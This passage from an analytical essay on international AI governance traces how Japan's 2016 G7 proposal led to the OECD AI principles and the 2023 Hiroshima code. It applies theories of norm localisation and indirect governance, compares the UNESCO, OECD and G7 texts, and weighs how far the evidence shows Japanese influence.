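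The G7 invited this kind of adaptation by letting each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar reservation in ASEAN's AI guide, which does not override any member's laws. The guide dates from 2024, and ASEAN extended it to generative AI in 2025. Acharya would expect ASEAN's members to protect their national authority in this way. But the resemblance doesn't show that ASEAN was adapting the Hiroshima code. Japan and Singapore have so far only planned to compare the two texts.

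Acharya's theory only partly explains what happened at the G20. China and Saudi Arabia accepted a passage on democratic values word for word, although the theory would lead one to expect them to rewrite it. The G20 instead loosened the commitments around the passage. Members probably left the wording alone because agreeable language required nothing of them.

The theory also doesn't account for the most damaging change to the principle of controllability. MIC's advisers weakened the principle's verb in Tokyo before the OECD had begun drafting, so the sender did much of the pruning that Acharya assumes recipients do.

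Some of the ideas Japan promoted abroad later shaped its own policy. According to CSIS, Japan's 2022 AI strategy had far fewer references to governance than comparable foreign strategies. But the OECD reported in 2024 that Japan had used the OECD principles to frame discussions in its AI Strategy Council. Japan's 2025 AI law also requires guidelines in line with international norms. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how people with a minority view at home use international norms to strengthen their position. MIC may have benefited in this way, though there is no evidence that it planned to.

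### Governing through intermediaries

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal have developed a theory of how governments and organisations act through others. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to do this. Under delegation, a government grants an agent authority that it can later withdraw. Under "orchestration", it finds a willing partner with similar goals and supports it with money, guidance or political endorsement, but cannot give it orders.

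Abbott and colleagues expect orchestration when a governing body has little capacity of its own and many members could block a formal grant of power. The G7 fits both conditions closely because it has no staff and needs consensus. It asked the OECD to analyse the 2023 questionnaire and later to run the reporting framework. Japan had already done something similar on its own by supporting the OECD's early work on AI with money and seconded officials.

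The theory also predicts the main weakness, which is that an orchestrator that chooses partners for their goals may end up with one that lacks the ability to do the work. The OECD is very good at surveys, drafting and publishing, but it has no power to inspect a company. Abbott and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments charged with verifying compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as an example of third-party monitoring, but AI has no equivalent.

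Abbott and colleagues' historical example of tax collection is even closer to the reporting framework. Early modern states relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes, which left a blind spot around the notables' own taxes. A framework in which developers describe their own safeguards has much the same blind spot. In the worst case, they warn, orchestration becomes "whitewashing", a show of governing with no effect. That label is too harsh for the Hiroshima reports, since a few of them name outside testers and thresholds.

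Two things fit the theory badly. Abbott and colleagues expect governments to insist on firm control over goals they consider very important. In September 2023 the G7's ministers called a code for developers one of the world's most urgent priorities, but they then chose the softest available method. Either consensus mattered more to them than urgency, or they were exaggerating. The theory also barely covers the content of rules, so it cannot explain why the OECD adopted a provision on shutting systems down that the G7, its supposed orchestrator, has never put into the code.

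Abbott and colleagues argue that where delegation is impossible, a weak arrangement should be compared with no governance at all. The code did well by that standard in 2023. The standard is higher now, at least in Europe, where the AI Act lets the Commission fine developers.

### What kept the work going between presidencies

Timing has little place in any of these theories, but it mattered a great deal here. As G7 chair in 2016, Japan could put AI on the agenda, but its term lasted only a year, so it needed the OECD's permanent staff to continue work on the subject until the principles were ready.

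People also carried the work between institutions. Nishigata went from MIC to the OECD and back, and Iida chaired groups in both the G7 and the OECD. In June 2025 Iida, who had by then left the ministry, moderated a panel and outlined the history from 2016 to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). Some of the people who did the work also supply the account of how well it went, which is a drawback for anyone studying the case.

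Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023. *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination*, written for that year's summit by the University of Tokyo's Technology Governance Policy Research Unit, presented the 2016 proposal as a precedent. It recommended common standards for assessing risk, research on how people and AI work together, better public understanding of AI, and forums for discussion, but it did not propose a code for developers. During its second presidency, Japan built on the OECD principles that it had helped to bring about during its first, but took most of the code's safety content from the White House. Japan's partnership with the OECD, its preference for non-binding rules and several of its officials carried over from one presidency to the next, but the principle of controllability did not. This suggests that a particular safety provision needs somebody to defend it at every stage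 of such a process, even after it has reached the agenda.

Takemi, in an article based partly on interviews, calls Japan's approach "bridge-weaving diplomacy". In her account, Japan first bridged the differences within the G7 and then tried to extend the result to a wider group of countries. The first step succeeded in that all the members accepted one text. The wider effort is harder to judge because it has so far produced memberships and meetings more than rules.

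### Wyckoff's assessment of the G7

In July 2023, with the Hiroshima talks under way, Wyckoff listed five strengths of the G7 as a body for governing AI:

- Geopolitical tensions had made its members more united.
- It brought the EU and the United States together with Britain, Canada and Japan, "all big AI players".
- Its structure connected working-level officials to national leaders.
- The OECD gave it continuity and helped with follow-up.
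- Through the OECD, seven countries could influence "38 + 6", apparently the OECD's members and the six countries then applying to join.

Two of the five concern Wyckoff's own employer, but the evidence supports those two best. Later events have weakened the first most. CSIS describes open tension between the United States and Europe at the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President Vance attacked European digital rules. It also reports concern about whether the G7 can still promote cooperation on AI. Three G7 members were also missing from the published lists of Paris Call signatories.

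Wyckoff named only one weakness, "a skewed, Western view of the world" that lacked the Global South and China. The absence of most developing countries is a different problem from China's absence. It is mainly a question of fairness, since these countries will live with systems they had no part in regulating. Callegari and Alaamer (2025), in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, warn that governance models from outside the Global South could steer its technological development. The OECD only partly fills this gap. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) names four developing countries that belong to it (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) and five others that adhere to its AI principles, of which only Egypt is African.

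Japan has tried to help through its Friends Group and a week-long course, which Takemi describes, for officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries. But teaching officials about a finished framework gives them much less influence than taking part in the negotiations would have.

China's absence is more directly a safety problem, because it has its own AI developers. The Japanese politician Masaaki Taira argued in a speech reported in Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* that tightening rules only in the West creates imbalance rather than safety. This is a stronger argument against strict binding rules than against the Hiroshima code, which places little burden on companies. Sheehan told the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine that countries have different values, and that the OECD deliberately works first with those that share its approach and then engages others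 on particular issues. That makes agreement faster, but so far it has not brought in China.

### A wider route through UNESCO

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The United States was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023, so *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) is not quite right to call the Recommendation the only international AI document agreed by all recognised countries. China was a member of UNESCO when it adopted the Recommendation, whereas the G7 included the United States but not China.

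| | UNESCO, 2021 | OECD, 2019 | Hiroshima code, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments at adoption | 193 members, including China | 42 countries, including the United States | Seven countries and the EU |
| Time to agree | Two years from the decision to draft | Twelve months from the decision to set up an expert group | About five months from the leaders' mandate |
| Mainly addressed to | Governments | AI actors and governments | Developers of advanced AI |
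| Human control | A principle of human oversight | One example of a safeguard | No duty to be able to stop a system |
| Dangerous capabilities | Nothing comparable to the code | General duty of safety | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication |

UNESCO was the slowest of the three, as one would expect with 193 members, but its text is not the weakest. It gives human oversight its own principle, which the OECD did not, and opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The G7 was faster and produced more technical detail, but part of that advantage came from timing. UNESCO finished a year before ChatGPT's release, while the G7 could copy the American companies' commitments.

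Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favors many separate efforts over a single strong body. It notes that the United Nations' secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's founders have called for something like the IAEA, but it considers this premature. The history of controllability gives Brookings' view some support. The OECD could restore the idea in 2024 because discussions elsewhere had revived it. If only one body had been in charge, a mistake in its first text might have lasted longer.

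But none of these many bodies acts as an inspector. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay, identifies the lack of red lines, particularly on AI that people cannot control or contain, as the main global gap. The members of a network can keep discussing red lines for years without anyone having the power to enforce them.

### How far one case can support general claims

This case shows that a country without the largest AI companies can start an international process, and that a larger group can adopt a smaller group's text almost unchanged. One case can't show how often either happens. People study the Takamatsu meeting because principles followed it, and a fair test would include presidencies whose proposals led to nothing. Japan was also lucky that its turn at the G7 presidency, which comes every seven years, began a month after ChatGPT came out.

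Similar texts are weak evidence of influence. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists of AI systems that governments use, explains that governments may write similar things because they face the same problems or because there are only so many words for describing AI. To show that ideas spread from one government to another, researchers need evidence of a connection, such as a copied template, technical help or shared professional networks. The path from Takamatsu includes all of these, but at different points. The G20 copied passages from the OECD, and the G7 copied passages from the White House. Japan's connections were mostly help and networks, so they are better evidence that Japan influenced the process than that it supplied the wording.

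Several kinds of evidence would suggest that the norms would have spread without Japan:

- **Plans older than Takamatsu.** OECD papers from before April 2016 might show that staff had already chosen AI for that year's forum.
- **Similar principles with no link to Japan.** Governments or companies might have reached the same list without contact with MIC, the G7 or the OECD.
- **Other people making the same proposals in the negotiations.** Drafts and comments from 2018 and 2019 would show who asked for what.

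There is some evidence of the second kind. In 2018, experts and civil society groups from many countries endorsed the Universal Guidelines for AI, twelve principles from a coalition called the Public Voice. The last principle is a duty to terminate a system if people can no longer control it, which is firmer than anything in Japan's 2017 draft. The guidelines came two years after Takamatsu, so they aren't fully independent evidence, but they show that others were advocating human control before the OECD's experts finished their work.

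The most useful missing document on the Hiroshima code is the transatlantic draft that Vestager promised in May 2023. If that draft already contained most of the code's 11 actions, another G7 presidency could probably have produced much the same code.
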